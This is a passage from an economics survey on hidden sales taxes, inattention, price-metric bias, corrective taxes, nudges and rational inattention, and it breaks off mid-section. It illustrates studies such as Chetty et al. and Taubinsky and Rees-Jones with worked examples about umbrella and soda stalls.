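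The researchers did collect some evidence that these choices reflect a misunderstanding. They asked 91 customers at a California supermarket about the local sales tax. Three-quarters gave the rate to within half a percentage point, and the typical customer correctly identified whether the tax applied for seven of eight products. In a separate exercise, students looked at a photograph of a shelf and wrote down what they would pay at the register for two items. Only 18% came within 25 cents of the right total when the shelf had ordinary price tags, compared with 75% when the tags included the tax.

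This looks like characterization failure, since people seem to know about the tax but leave it out when they add up the bill. The evidence is indirect, however, because the customers and the students were different people, and the students weren't buying anything.

### Toiletries and beer

The supermarket's shelf prices excluded the 7.375% sales tax. For three weeks in early 2006, the researchers added extra tags showing the price with tax for about 750 cosmetics, hair accessories and deodorants. They compared sales of these products with sales of other toiletries in the store and with sales in two similar stores nearby.

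Relative to these comparisons, sales of the tagged products fell by about 8%. The tags should not have changed sales if shoppers already took the tax into account. If shoppers normally ignored it, sales should have fallen by almost 12%, the researchers' estimate of the effect of a 7.375% price rise. The actual fall was about 65% of that, so θ is about 1 − 0.65 = 0.35.

Sales weren't unusual in the three weeks before or after the experiment. To find out how often such a fall happens by chance, the researchers repeated their analysis on 4,725 combinations of stores, periods and products where nobody had changed the tags. About 7% of these showed a fall at least as large. But the 750 new tags might have put shoppers off for reasons unrelated to the tax.

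Beer provides a test that doesn't have this problem. American states charge an excise tax on beer, which is included in the posted price, and most also charge a sales tax, which the shop adds at the register. The researchers used changes in both taxes between 1970 and 2003. On average across their estimates, a 1% price increase from the excise tax reduced beer consumption by 0.84%, while one from the sales tax reduced it by 0.03%.

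Part of this gap arises because a sales tax also makes many other goods more expensive, so it raises beer's relative price less than a tax on beer alone would. Chetty and colleagues raise the 0.03% to 0.05% to allow for this, which gives a θ of 0.06. The gap was still there after three years, so drinkers weren't just slow to learn about changes in the sales tax.

### When buyers have to cut back elsewhere

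The simple formula assumes that people would want the same amount of the taxed good if they were slightly poorer. This is reasonable for deodorant but not for a car. Someone who buys a car without noticing the tax still pays it, and may have to spend less on food. Chetty and colleagues show that the tax can cause a deadweight loss even if it doesn't change which car they buy.

For example, suppose a woman has $40,000 to spend on a car and food, and her utility is √(c × f), where c is the price of the car before tax and f is what she spends on food. She is best off when she spends equal amounts on each, so she chooses a $20,000 car. She then discovers that she owes 10% tax on it, which leaves $18,000 for food.

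If the government had taken $2,000 from her at the start, she would have spent $19,000 on the car and $19,000 on food. Instead she has too much car and too little food, which is worth only as much to her as $37,947 split equally between the two. The deadweight loss is $38,000 minus that amount, or about $53. By the same method, a visible 10% tax would cause a loss of about $43, so hiding the tax makes the loss larger in this case, although the visible tax would raise slightly less revenue.

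The size of the loss depends on how people adjust their budgets. If the woman could borrow to pay for food and buy a cheaper car next time, she might come close to dividing her money over the years in the best way.

*Optimal tax salience* (2015) shows that a government could in principle avoid the whole loss by combining taxes that differ in visibility. A visible tax leads the woman to choose a car that is too cheap, at about $18,200, and a hidden tax leads her to choose one that is too expensive, at $20,000. Some mixture of the two would lead her to the $19,000 car, but that mixture would be wrong for someone who notices the hidden tax.

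### The same average attention, four times the loss

Differences in buyers' attention to a tax matter even for cheap goods. *Attention Variation and Welfare* (Taubinsky and Rees-Jones, 2018) shows that the deadweight loss depends on how much that attention varies across buyers as well as on its average.

Suppose a stall sells umbrellas at cost and loses an average of two sales a day for each dollar added to the price. The government introduces a hidden $1 tax. The table compares three patterns of attention, assuming that attentive and inattentive buyers value umbrellas equally.

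| Who notices the tax | Sales lost per day | Average surplus per lost sale | Deadweight loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, in full | 2 | $0.50 | $1.00 |
| Everyone, as if it were a quarter of its size | 0.5 | $0.125 | $0.0625 |
| A quarter of buyers in full, the rest not at all | 0.5 | $0.50 | $0.25 |

In the last two rows, the average θ is 0.25 and the stall loses the same number of sales, but the welfare loss is four times as large in the last row. When everyone reacts to a quarter of the tax, the only people who stop buying are those who value an umbrella at no more than 25 cents above cost. When a quarter of buyers notice the whole tax, the umbrellas no longer go to the people who value them most. Some of those who stop buying value an umbrella at almost a dollar above cost, while inattentive buyers who value one at barely its cost still buy it.

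Because the loss from each buyer depends on the square of her θ, the formula for a group uses the average of θ², which equals the square of the average plus the variance:

deadweight loss ≈ ½t²s × (average θ² + variance of θ),

where "average θ²" means that we average first and then square. In the last row, the square of the average is 0.0625 and the variance is 0.1875, so the loss is $0.25. If attention is related to how much people value the product, the average and variance must describe those who are close to indifferent about buying it, since they are the ones a small tax affects.

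A tax can therefore cause a loss even when total sales don't change. Suppose the stall sells tickets for a fixed number of seats, with the same demand and mixture of buyers as in the last row. The seller cuts the posted price by 25 cents to fill every seat. Attentive buyers see that the full price has risen by 75 cents, while inattentive buyers think it has fallen by 25 cents. Some inattentive buyers now take seats that attentive buyers valued more. The resulting loss is about 19 cents, but the ordinary formula gives a loss of zero because sales haven't changed.

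### How much shoppers differ

To measure these differences, Taubinsky and Rees-Jones ran an online shopping experiment with 2,998 adults from the 45 US states with a sales tax. Participants named the highest tag price they would pay for each of 20 household products. One group faced their local sales tax, another faced three times that tax, and a third faced no tax. Everyone then repeated the task with no tax. Some participants received $20 to spend. For each of them, the researchers drew a random price for one product, and the participant bought it if the price was below their stated limit. This gave participants a reason to name their true limits.

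Suppose someone would pay at most $10 for a bottle of detergent without tax. If the tax is 7%, the highest tag price she should accept is about $9.35, but if she forgets the tax, she will name $10. On average, participants reacted to the usual tax as if it were 25% of its actual size, which in this example means naming about $9.83. The researchers used the group with no tax to correct for a tendency to name lower prices the second time.

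The estimate is close to the one from the supermarket, and more precise. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones report a standard error, a measure of likely sampling error, of about 0.1, and calculate standard errors of roughly 0.18 for the supermarket experiment and 0.67 for the beer study. As in the supermarket survey, most people knew their local tax rate when asked, and 74% were within half a percentage point of it.

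The researchers excluded people who misunderstood which tax applied in the experiment, because these people might pay proper attention to taxes in a real shop. Including them would have reduced the average θ to about 0.1.

The spread of θ across people was harder to estimate. Each person's answers fluctuated too much between rounds for the researchers to calculate it from individual scores, so they asked participants whether they would have named higher prices in the first round if there had been no tax. Among those who faced the usual tax, 6% said yes, and their average θ was 1.10. Another 56% said "maybe a little" and averaged 0.44. The remaining 38% said no and averaged −0.17, which is not statistically different from zero.

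Taubinsky and Rees-Jones estimate from the gaps between these groups that the variance of θ is at least 0.132. They account for possible differences between the groups in the tax rates people faced and the prices they named. The true variance is probably higher, because people who gave the same answer also differ from one another. If everyone noticed either the whole tax or none of it, the variance would be 0.19.

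At the umbrella stall, a variance of 0.132 would raise the loss from about 6 cents to 19 cents. An analyst who ignored inattention and applied the ordinary formula to the lost sales would get 25 cents, which is closer to the truth than the 6 cents from correcting only for average inattention. Differences between people matter less in the group that faced triple taxes, but they still raise the estimated loss by over 40%.

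The 95% confidence interval for the variance is wide, from about 0.05 to 0.25, but even a variance at the bottom of that range would nearly double the loss. The researchers also have to assume that people's survey answers are related to the prices they named only through their attention to the tax. If someone named low prices in the first round because she wasn't in the mood to shop, and later remembered them and blamed the tax, the researchers would count her as attentive and might overestimate how much people differ.

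### When a higher tax attracts attention

Participants who faced triple taxes reacted as if those taxes were 48% of their actual size, so people seem to be more attentive when more money is at stake. Tax increases are therefore more costly than an analyst would predict from behavior under the current tax.

Suppose everyone at the umbrella stall has a θ of 0.25 and the government raises the tax from $1 to $3. If θ stays at 0.25, the loss rises by 50 cents, from about 6 cents to 56 cents. If θ rises to 0.5, the loss rises by about $2.19, to $2.25, because customers respond to the extra $2 and also to part of the original dollar that they used to overlook. On the same assumptions about θ, Taubinsky and Rees-Jones find that the correct estimate of the extra loss is more than four times the one based on constant attention.

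They warn that attention to a real tax increase might differ from attention in the experiment. Participants may have noticed the triple tax partly because it was unusual, and that effect would wear off. But shoppers may also need time to change their habits, so their attention might keep growing after a real increase.

### Bounds when only total sales are known

Most analysts have sales figures but no survey of individual shoppers. They can estimate the average θ for a small tax, but not its variance, by comparing how sales respond to the tax with how they respond to the price. The umbrella stall loses half a sale a day whether every buyer notices a quarter of the tax or a quarter of buyers notice all of it and the rest notice none.

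Brusco and Glass (2020), in *Attending to inattention*, show that this problem also arises when people choose how much to buy, not just whether to buy. They propose reporting the range of losses consistent with the sales figures. This range is easy to calculate when each person's demand is a straight line.

The loss is smallest if everyone pays the same attention. It is largest if people are as different as possible, with some ignoring the tax and the rest reacting to it as strongly as the analyst thinks anyone could. If m is the average θ and M is the highest θ he considers possible, the loss lies between

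½t²s × m² and ½t²s × mM.

At the umbrella stall, m is 0.25. If nobody overreacts to the tax, M is 1 and the loss is between about 6 and 25 cents. The upper bound then equals the ordinary formula's figure. If some people might react as though the tax were twice its size, the upper bound doubles to 50 cents.

The upper bound is M/m times the lower one, so the range is widest when average attention is low. If M is 1, the upper bound is about three times the lower one for the supermarket estimate of θ, but about 17 times for the beer estimate. Sales figures alone can therefore leave much uncertainty about the taxes that people overlook most.

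Data on individuals can narrow the range. With the minimum variance that Taubinsky and Rees-Jones found, the lower bound at the umbrella stall rises from 6 cents to 19 cents, while the upper bound stays at 25 cents if nobody overreacts. It is unclear from their data whether anybody does. People who said they would have named higher prices without the tax had an average θ slightly above 1, but the estimate is too imprecise to show that they overreacted.

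## Measuring a bias in money and correcting it

Besides overlooking a tax, people may buy too much soda because they don't know how much sugar it contains or because they give too little thought to their future health. Economists express such errors in dollars to compare them with prices. The price-metric bias, γ, is the price change that would alter demand as much as the bias does. If a customer buys soda as though each can were worth $0.50 more to her than it is, her γ is $0.50, because she buys as much as she would without the bias if the price were $0.50 lower.

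### One number for many errors

Mullainathan, Schwartzstein and Congdon (2012), in *A Reduced-Form Approach to Behavioral Public Finance*, build a general method on this idea. Someone with no bias takes an action if its benefit, b, exceeds its price, p. Someone with a bias takes it if

b + ε > p,

where ε is the size of her error in dollars, and so plays the same role as γ. The approach is "reduced-form" because it uses the size of the error and leaves out the psychology behind it.

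Each kind of error has its own formula for ε. A shopper who notices only a fraction θ of a tax t has an ε of (1 − θ)t, so if she notices a quarter of a $1 tax, she buys as though the item were worth 75 cents more. For someone who gives too little weight to the future, ε is the part of the future harm she ignores. If a bag of chips will do $2 of harm to her health and she counts only 70% of it, ε is 60 cents. An analyst who knows that ε is 60 cents can work out a corrective tax without knowing whether impatience or ignorance caused the error.

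The formula covers only errors. A worker may turn down a job because it pays less than his last one, and the drop in pay may really make him unhappy. Mullainathan and colleagues would include that unhappiness in b, as part of what the job is worth to him. An analyst must therefore decide whether an influence on a choice belongs in b or ε before using the formula. Mullainathan and colleagues assume the policymaker has already decided this, and they note that in Bernheim and Rangel's framework, deciding amounts to trusting the choices people make under one particular condition.

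### The best uniform tax

Suppose a stall sells soda at cost and, like the umbrella stall, loses two sales a day for each dollar added to the price. If every customer overvalues a soda by $0.50, the stall sells one soda a day too many. That soda is really worth up to $0.50 less to its buyer than it costs to make, so the average loss is $0.25. A $0.50 tax raises the price enough to offset the overvaluation, which eliminates the extra sale and the loss.

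Now suppose that the $0.50 reflects taste, so nobody was buying too many sodas. The same tax still prevents one sale a day, but the buyer would have gained an average of $0.25 from it, so the tax creates a loss of $0.25. The stall's sales are the same in the two cases, before and after the tax, so we can't tell from them whether the tax does good or harm.

Customers may also differ in how biased they are. Suppose half of them have a γ of zero and half have a γ of $1. The average is still $0.50, and a tax of $0.50 is still the best single rate, but it matches nobody's bias. Unbiased customers give up half a soda a day that was worth buying, and biased customers still buy half a soda a day too many. Each group loses $0.125, for a total of $0.25.

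| How much customers overvalue a soda | Daily loss without a tax | Daily loss with a $0.50 tax |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone by $0.50 | $0.25 | $0 |
| Nobody | $0 | $0.25 |
| Half by $1, half not at all | $0.50 | $0.25 |

If s is the number of sales lost for each dollar added to the price, the general formula is

loss = ½s × [(average γ − t)² + variance of γ].

A uniform tax can bring the squared term to zero, but it can't reduce the variance.

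As with attention to a tax, the average and variance must describe marginal buyers, those who are close to indifferent about buying. If the government raises the tax by a cent, the customers who stop buying are those for whom a soda's true value plus γ just equaled the price, which is the cost plus t. The soda's true value to such a customer therefore exceeds its cost by t − γ. If γ is greater than t, the soda was worth less to the customer than it cost to supply, so the sale did harm. The government should keep raising the tax until t equals the average γ of the customers who stop buying because of the increase.

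This rule holds when nothing else distorts the market. Allcott, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?*, also allow for harm to other people and prices above cost. The best tax is then the average bias of marginal buyers, plus any harm to others, minus the sellers' markup over cost. If each soda costs the public health system $0.20 and the stall charges $0.30 above cost, the best tax for a bias of $0.50 is $0.40. If the stall charges $0.50 above cost and nobody else is harmed, the markup already offsets the bias. Correcting the customers' bias would then reduce total surplus, because they would buy too little.

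### Hidden taxes, revenue and the poor

Farhi and Gabaix (2020), in *Optimal Taxation with Behavioral Agents*, generalize the rule to many goods, to taxes that people misperceive, and to governments that also want to raise revenue or help the poor. For each good, they measure the gap between its price and what one more unit is really worth to the buyer. For someone on the verge of buying a soda, this gap is γ. Their formula for the best tax has separate terms for raising revenue, redistributing income and correcting errors.

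Farhi and Gabaix illustrate the gap with a man who smokes a pack a day, using estimates by Gruber and Kőszegi. Each pack does $35 of future harm to his health, but he counts only 70% of it, so he ignores $10.50. If a tax raises the price by $1, he smokes 0.14 fewer packs a day. A rational smoker would be about $1 a day worse off. This smoker also pays about $1 more, but he avoids 0.14 × $10.50 = $1.47 of harm he had ignored. He is about 47 cents a day better off, even if he gets none of the tax revenue back.

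That result depends on the 70% figure. If he counted 80% of the harm and responded to the price in the same way, he would ignore only $7 a pack. The price rise would then save him 98 cents of ignored harm and leave him slightly worse off overall.

A corrective tax has to be larger when buyers don't fully notice it. If the tax is added at the till and everyone notices only half of it, correcting a bias of $1 takes a tax of $2. For a tax meant to raise revenue, the best rate is about four times as high when people notice half of the tax as when they notice all of it, because the deadweight loss from a given tax falls to a quarter.

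When attention differs between buyers, no single rate suits them all. In their 2017 draft, Farhi and Gabaix derive the best corrective tax for people with straight-line demand:

t = average of (γ × θ) / average of θ².

They apply this to the estimates of Taubinsky and Rees-Jones, who found an average θ of 0.25 and a variance of about 0.13. With those estimates, if everyone overvalued soda by $0.50, the best hidden tax would be about $0.65. If everyone had a θ of 0.25, it would be $2. The best tax is lower when attention varies because a $2 tax would be far too high for the minority who notice all of it. If attention varies enough, a limit on quantity may work better than any tax, and subsidizing a substitute such as diet soda may help.

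Corrective taxes can also conflict with the aim of redistribution. If an error is more common among the poor, a tax that corrects it takes more money from them. Farhi and Gabaix see an advantage here for nudges, such as labels, reminders and defaults. Nudges change how a choice is presented but leave prices and options alone. In their model, a nudge against smoking changes what a smoker buys, as a tax would, without taking his money, although it may make him feel worse.

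### Where the number comes from

Researchers can't separate bias from taste using sales alone, so they need another way to estimate what people would buy if they made no error. One option is to give people information and see how their choices change. Farhi and Gabaix give the example of a 2015 study by Allcott and Taubinsky, which compared purchases of energy-saving light bulbs with and without information about the potential savings.

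Suppose a shopper will pay $1 extra for an efficient bulb, and $4 extra once she knows how much electricity it saves. She was undervaluing the bulb by $3, so her γ for it is −$3, and the corrective tax is negative, meaning a subsidy. This holds only if the information removes her whole error and does nothing else. If she doesn't fully believe the savings, her error is larger than $3. Her error is smaller than $3 if she names a higher price to please the researchers, or focuses so much on electricity that she overlooks her dislike of the bulb's light.

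Giving people information is less useful for measuring bias when they already know the facts but can't resist. For sugary drinks, Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky proposed in 2019 to estimate bias from surveys of nutrition knowledge and self-control. They compare how much people drink with how much they would drink if they were well informed and had no trouble controlling themselves. The analyst converts the difference into dollars by dividing it by the drop in consumption for each dollar added to the price. If the stall's customers buy one soda a day more than they would with full knowledge and self-control, and each dollar added to the price cuts sales by two a day, the average γ is $0.50.

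Like the comparison with pharmacists, this method requires that people who know more want the same things as otherwise similar people who know less. If some people find soda easy to resist because they never liked it much, the analyst will count some of other people's taste for soda as error and recommend too high a tax.

Allcott and colleagues (2025) used the survey method for drinks, but for cars they calculated the right answer from each person's earlier answers. They first asked American car owners how far they drove in a year and what they paid for gas. Next, participants said how much they would pay to lease each of several sedans if gas were free. Finally, they chose between a car that gets 23 miles per gallon and one that gets 30, at a range of prices, this time paying for gas themselves.

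Suppose a woman drives 13,800 miles a year, pays $2.50 a gallon, and would value the two cars equally if gas were free. The less efficient car uses 600 gallons a year and the other uses 460, so she should be willing to pay up to $350 a year more for the efficient one. If she will pay only $250 more, her γ for the less efficient car is $100. The calculation assumes that her valuations with free gas are accurate. She also wasn't really leasing a car, although her payment for taking part depended on how close she came to the right answer.

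### Labels that cut sales and may do harm

Allcott and colleagues show that a nudge can increase the welfare loss even when it moves average behavior in the intended direction, which researchers often count as success. At the stall, half the customers overvalue a soda by $1, and the other half are health enthusiasts who value it correctly. With no tax, the daily loss is 50 cents. The government then requires a warning label. The biased customers ignore it, but the enthusiasts become so worried that they undervalue a soda by $0.50. Sales fall by half a soda a day, but the daily loss rises to 62.5 cents.

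If the label had instead reduced the bias of the biased customers from $1 to $0.50 and had no effect on the enthusiasts, sales would have fallen by the same amount and the loss would have dropped to 12.5 cents. The formula for the loss still applies if γ includes the label's effect on each person. A label can bring the average γ closer to zero while increasing its variance.

A label can also do harm by helping only some people. Suppose everyone overvalues a soda by $0.50, and a $0.50 tax has removed the resulting loss. A new label then fully corrects half the customers and has no effect on the others. The corrected customers still face a tax on an error they no longer make. Even if the government lowers the tax to $0.25, the new best rate, a loss of about 6 cents remains. Without any tax, the same label would have halved the loss, from 25 cents to 12.5 cents. When the tax is always set at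 its best rate, the label matters only through its effect on the variance of the bias across customers, apart from any distress it causes.

Allcott and colleagues measured that variance by asking people to value cars or drinks before and after seeing a label. People's answers fluctuate even without a label, so the researchers used a control group that saw none to estimate how much of the variation was noise. In the drinks experiment, participants chose between sugary and sugar-free versions of similar flavors, and about a fifth received a drink they had chosen.

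The labels reduced demand for inefficient cars and for sugary drinks, but by much less than the average distortion from bias and harm to others, which was about 3% of the price for cars and 95% for sugary drinks. The labels' effects also varied widely across people, with a standard deviation three times the average effect for cars and twice the average for drinks. The car labels did not have larger effects on more biased people, and the drink labels had larger effects on less biased people.

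The estimates therefore imply that the labels made people's errors more unequal. With no tax, the drink labels slightly raised total surplus and the car labels slightly lowered it. With the best tax in place, both sets of labels lowered it.

Graphic health warnings reduced what people would pay for sugary drinks by more than enlarged nutrition facts did, but the researchers estimate that the warnings did less good overall, because their effects varied more from person to person and were weaker on the most biased people. Participants also found the warnings highly unpleasant, which the comparison of errors doesn't include.

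The drink results depend on the accuracy of the survey measure of bias, and the car results come from hypothetical leases. Allcott and colleagues doubt that their exact figures apply outside the experiments. They are more confident that the spread of errors matters in other markets, and the soda stall arithmetic supports this without relying on their data.

### What a nudge's effect reveals about a bias

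Most studies of nudges report only how much average behavior changed. In *The Value of Behavioral Policies*, List, Rodemeier and colleagues (2026) try to draw conclusions about welfare from such results. They collected 1,289 estimates from 610 studies of nudges and price changes in the markets for electricity, water, cigarettes, alcohol and flu vaccines. Nudges reduced electricity use by 4.75% on average, about as much as an 11% tax would. The average cigarette nudge had an effect similar to a 28% price increase, or about $2.25 a pack.

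Their main calculation assumes that a nudge removes all of each person's bias. If smokers behave after a nudge as though the price had risen by $2.25, they must have been overvaluing a pack by $2.25. On this assumption, the best tax or subsidy does more good than the nudge in every market except cigarettes. For electricity, the tax produces a gain of $744 per household per year, and the nudge produces $104. Most of the tax's advantage there has little to do with bias, because 19 of its 20 cents per kilowatt-hour are for pollution.

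Without that assumption, the effect of a nudge no longer equals the bias. If a nudge removes only part of everyone's bias, then

average bias = price change equivalent to the nudge / share of the bias removed.

List and colleagues take the share from the experiments of Allcott and colleagues, using 44% for electricity and water and 17% for the three health markets. With these lower shares, the same data imply larger errors, so the estimated gains from taxes and nudges both rise. The gains from taxes rise more, and they now exceed the gains from nudges for cigarettes too. List and colleagues therefore regard their conclusion, that price policies usually do more good in total, as robust.

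The ranking may be robust, but the estimated size of the bias depends on how much of it nudges are assumed to remove. The current American cigarette tax averages $3.01 a pack. In the main calculation, the best tax is $3.00, including 68 cents for harm to others, so an extra nudge would reduce smoking too much and cost each smoker about $6 a year. If nudges remove only 17% of the bias, the formula gives a bias of about $13 a pack and a best tax of about $14. The existing tax would then be far too low, and another nudge might help.

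List and colleagues also assume in these calculations that a nudge reduces everyone's bias by the same share, whereas Allcott and colleagues found uneven and poorly targeted effects. List and colleagues acknowledge that accounting for this unevenness would lower their estimates of the gains from nudges.

A nudge might not correct any error. Suppose a label at the soda stall reduces sales by as much as a 10-cent price increase. If the label removes everyone's bias, the bias was 10 cents, and the best tax without the label is also 10 cents. If it removes a fifth of the bias, the best tax is 50 cents. If it only frightens customers who already knew what they were drinking, there was no bias to correct, the best tax is zero, and the label causes the loss. All three explanations fit the same sales figures, so to choose among them the analyst needs a separate measure of the error, like the gas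 costs in the car experiment.

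## Whether inattention is a cost or a mistake

The formulas for hidden taxes treat an overlooked price as an error and leave out the effort of noticing it. But a shopper who ignores the sales tax on a $3 deodorant may have sensibly decided that 21 cents isn't worth the arithmetic. Economists call this rational inattention: people stop gathering information when the effort outweighs the benefit they expect. If inattention is a mistake, people overlook things that would have been worth noticing. Both explanations can fit the same purchases, but they differ on whether more attention would make the shopper better off.

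### The unchecked bill

Suppose one restaurant bill in ten contains a $20 overcharge, so checking a bill saves $2 on average, and a customer doesn't check hers. If she would pay $3 to avoid the effort of checking, she is right not to check, and a rule that forces her to leaves her $1 worse off on average. If checking takes almost no effort, she is making a mistake, and the same rule leaves her about $2 better off. A label that shows any overcharge at a glance leaves her about $2 better off in both cases.

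| Policy | Checking takes $3 of effort | Checking takes almost no effort |
|---|---|---|
| Make her check | Loses $1 | Gains $2 |
| Clear label | Gains $2 | Gains $2 |

These figures cover only the customer, not the restaurant, which loses whatever overcharge she avoids. Bernheim and colleagues would call her decision improvable in both columns, because a planner with the same bill could catch the overcharge, but a mistake only in the second column.

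The size of the effort therefore matters most for policies that increase attention, such as reminders, compulsory disclosures and click-through screens. It matters less for policies that reduce the attention a good choice requires, such as price tags that include the tax, though it can still affect how large their benefit is. For example, a customer who already checks her bills, at $1 of effort each, would catch the overcharge without the label, so the label is worth only the $1 of effort it saves her.

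### What rational inattention requires

In models of rational inattention, a person chooses how to look into a question and what to do after each thing she might learn. She maximizes

expected value of u(a, ω) − K(π),

where ω is the truth she is unsure about, a is her action, u is her payoff, π is her way of finding out, and K is what finding out costs her. For the restaurant customer, ω is whether the bill is right, π is either checking or not checking, and K is the effort. A common version makes K proportional to the expected fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty. On that version, becoming certain about a 50–50 question costs a little over twice as much as becoming certain about something already 90% likely.

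In *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, Caplin and Dean (2015) developed a test that doesn't assume any particular information cost function K. The test requires unusually detailed data because, as Caplin (2016) points out in *Measuring and Modeling Attention*, ordinary choice data don't separate what people want from what they perceive. The researcher has to know the truth and the payoffs, and observe how often people take each action when each possibility is true.

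Suppose a screen shows a crowd of red and blue dots, with either color equally likely to be in the majority. A subject wins a prize if she names the right color. Her choices must pass two checks:

1. She makes the best use of what she has learned. If red is in the majority only 40% of the times she says "red", she fails, because she would win more often by saying "blue" on those occasions.
2. She could not gain by moving her attention from one task to another. Suppose she is right 90% of the time when the prize is $1 and 70% of the time when it is $10. She wins 90 cents plus $7 on average, or $7.90. If she swapped her levels of attention, she would win 70 cents plus $9, or $9.70, for the same total effort. No cost of information can explain this.

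With more than two tasks, the second check also covers longer chains of swaps. Caplin and Dean prove that choices pass both checks if and only if some cost of information would make them optimal.

The test can also put limits on the cost. If the subject is right 70% of the time for a $1 prize and 90% of the time for a $10 prize, the extra 20 points of accuracy must cost her at least 20 cents, because she didn't make the effort for the smaller prize, and at most $2, because she did for the larger one.

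But someone who is right 70% of the time whichever prize is offered also passes the test. The analyst would conclude that raising her accuracy by 20 percentage points would cost her at least $2, although she may never have considered looking harder. So while failing the test counts against rational inattention, passing it shows only that some cost would explain her choices, not that she would bear that cost if she looked harder.

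### Does attention rise with the stakes?

If attention is costly, people should be more attentive when more money is at stake. In Taubinsky and Rees-Jones's experiment, tripling the tax roughly doubled the average attention weight, which supports this prediction. Shoppers were also more likely to underreact to the tax on products under $5 than on more expensive ones. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones describe earlier evidence as mixed. One study found that taxpayers were more attentive to information about capital gains when it was worth more to them. Another found no clear difference in attention between an 8% and a 22% sales tax, but its estimates were too imprecise to rule out a large difference.

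In *Rules of Thumb and Attention Elasticities*, Morrison and Taubinsky (2019) work out what a cost of attention implies for the attention weight, θ. In a simple version of their model, a shopper thinks an item is equally likely to carry no tax or a $1 tax. The item is in fact taxed, and finding out would take effort equivalent to 20 cents. If she doesn't find out, she allows 50 cents for the tax.

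Suppose she values the item at 70 cents more than its tag price. Without checking, she would buy it and lose 30 cents if it is taxed. She thinks this is 50% likely, so checking is worth 15 cents and she doesn't bother. If she valued the item at only 55 cents more than the tag price, checking would be worth 22.5 cents. She would check, discover the tax and not buy. The dividing line is 60 cents, where checking is worth 20 cents, just enough to justify the effort. She therefore acts as though the $1 tax were 60 cents, and her θ is 0.6. With a $3 tax, the dividing line is $2.60 and her θ is about 0.87. Her error is 40 cents in both cases, but it is a smaller share of the larger tax.

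Morrison and Taubinsky tested such predictions on 1,534 American shoppers. Each shopper considered three household products in three online stores. One store charged no sales tax, one charged the shopper's local tax, and one charged three times the local tax. Tag prices ranged from $4 to about $14. The table shows the average θ.

| Tag prices included | Local tax | Triple tax |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $4.60 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
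| All prices | 0.48 | 0.79 |

Attention rose with the dollar amount of tax owed, whether the increase came from a higher price or a higher tax rate. This helps answer the worry that people notice a triple tax only because it is strange, since an ordinary tax on a more expensive product isn't strange.

As in the model, the error in dollars need not shrink as the tax rises. If the averages for all prices applied to a $10 item with a 7% local tax, shoppers would overlook about 36 cents of the 70-cent tax and 44 cents of the $2.10 triple tax.

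About 70% of these shoppers gave their local tax rate to within half a percentage point, and 63% could calculate the tax on an $8 item to within five cents. Among those who could do the calculation, the average θ for the local tax was still only 0.52. False beliefs and poor arithmetic therefore explain little of the underreaction, and neither would explain why people react more fully to larger taxes. More likely, shoppers calculate the tax only when enough money is involved.

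### People who overreact

A shopper who treats a 7% tax as 10%, because 10% is easier to calculate, reacts too strongly. If effort corrects errors of every kind, higher stakes should make her react less and make shoppers who underreact respond more. This prediction is more demanding than a rise in the average reaction, which might happen just because bigger taxes annoy people.

Such shoppers are hard to identify because individual answers are erratic. About a third of participants accepted a higher tag price for at least one product when it carried the local tax than when it was tax-free. Morrison and Taubinsky therefore used each person's choices about one product to sort people into a high group (the quarter who seemed to react most to the local tax) and a low group. They then measured each group's θ from choices about the other two products.

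The low group's θ rose from 0.25 under the local tax to 0.64 under the triple tax. The high group's rose less, from 1.04 to 1.20. The smaller rise fits the prediction, but the high group's average moved away from 1. Morrison and Taubinsky reply that this group probably contains both people who overreact and people who underreact, and that the increases among those who underreact may have outweighed the decreases among those who overreact.

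Morrison and Taubinsky's evidence that some people do reduce their θ comes from a statistical bound. It implies that some shoppers react to the local tax as if it were more than twice its size, and that at least one person's θ falls by 0.94 or more when the tax triples. The 0.94 figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence limit of only 0.16. They also estimate that the earlier lower bound on how much θ varies between people was about ten times too low. If so, the losses from uneven attention are larger than that bound suggested.

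### Three customers who check the same bills

All this makes it hard to argue that people ignore a fixed share of every tax, but it doesn't show that attention costs them as much as their behavior suggests. Suppose three restaurant customers check a bill only if checking would save more than $3 on average. None of them checks when the average saving is $2.

| Customer | True effort of checking | Effect of making her check when it saves $2 |
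|---|---|---|
| Judges everything correctly | $3.00 | Loses $1.00 |
| Thinks overcharges are a fifth as common as they are | $0.60 | Gains $1.40 |
| Thinks checking takes $3 of effort | $0.10 | Gains $1.90 |

All three customers respond to the stakes identically, so an analyst who saw only which bills they checked would attribute a $3 attention cost to each. The full $3 is a welfare cost for the first customer, but only 60 cents is for the second and 10 cents for the third. The second customer has a real attention cost and is also making a mistake.

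To tell the customers apart, the analyst needs to change what they believe. If he tells them how common overcharges are, only the second customer will start checking her bills when doing so saves $2. If he gets them to check a few bills, the third may discover how easy checking is. Neither is sure to learn on her own, because a customer who doesn't check her bills can't find out how often she is overcharged or how easy checking is.

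A rough way to test a claimed cost of attention is to compare it with the time the effort takes. A shopper who acts as if a ten-second calculation costs 20 cents is valuing her time at $72 an hour. She may dislike arithmetic that much, and Morrison and Taubinsky mention that people may find it unpleasant to think about taxes. If so, her dislike is part of her welfare, and an analyst evaluating a policy that makes her do the calculation has to count it. But if she only expects to dislike it, the analyst should count what she would actually feel.

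Taubinsky and Rees-Jones leave mental effort out of their welfare formula because they don't think there is enough evidence to put a value on it. They also cite a 2007 result by Chetty and colleagues that leaving it out makes a negligible difference when taxes are small. Halving the tax roughly halves the number of buyers close enough to indifferent for the tax to change their decision, the share of those buyers for whom checking the tax is worth the effort, and the most that checking could save each of them. The total cost of effort therefore falls to about an eighth, while the deadweight loss falls only to about a quarter.

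This argument requires buyers to know, before they make the effort, whether it would change their decision. If they have to do the calculation to find out, people who would have bought anyway will make the effort too. At the umbrella stall, the hidden $1 tax caused a deadweight loss of at most 25 cents a day when nobody overreacted. If 30 customers a day each spent a cent's worth of effort on the tax, the total would be 30 cents, which is more than that loss.

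### Do people know what attention is worth?

Attention may increase with the stakes, but by too little. *Is Attention Produced Optimally?* (Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues, 2023) tests for this error by measuring how much people value tools that make attention easier.

Suppose a planning tool raises a student's chance of finishing a course module from 60% to 80%. If the reward for finishing goes up by $10 and the tool still adds 20 percentage points, the tool should be worth $2 more to her. She may also work harder for the larger reward, but this barely affects the calculation because someone who has already chosen the best level of effort gains almost nothing from changing it slightly. The researchers can therefore check whether her valuation rises by the right amount without knowing how burdensome she finds the effort.

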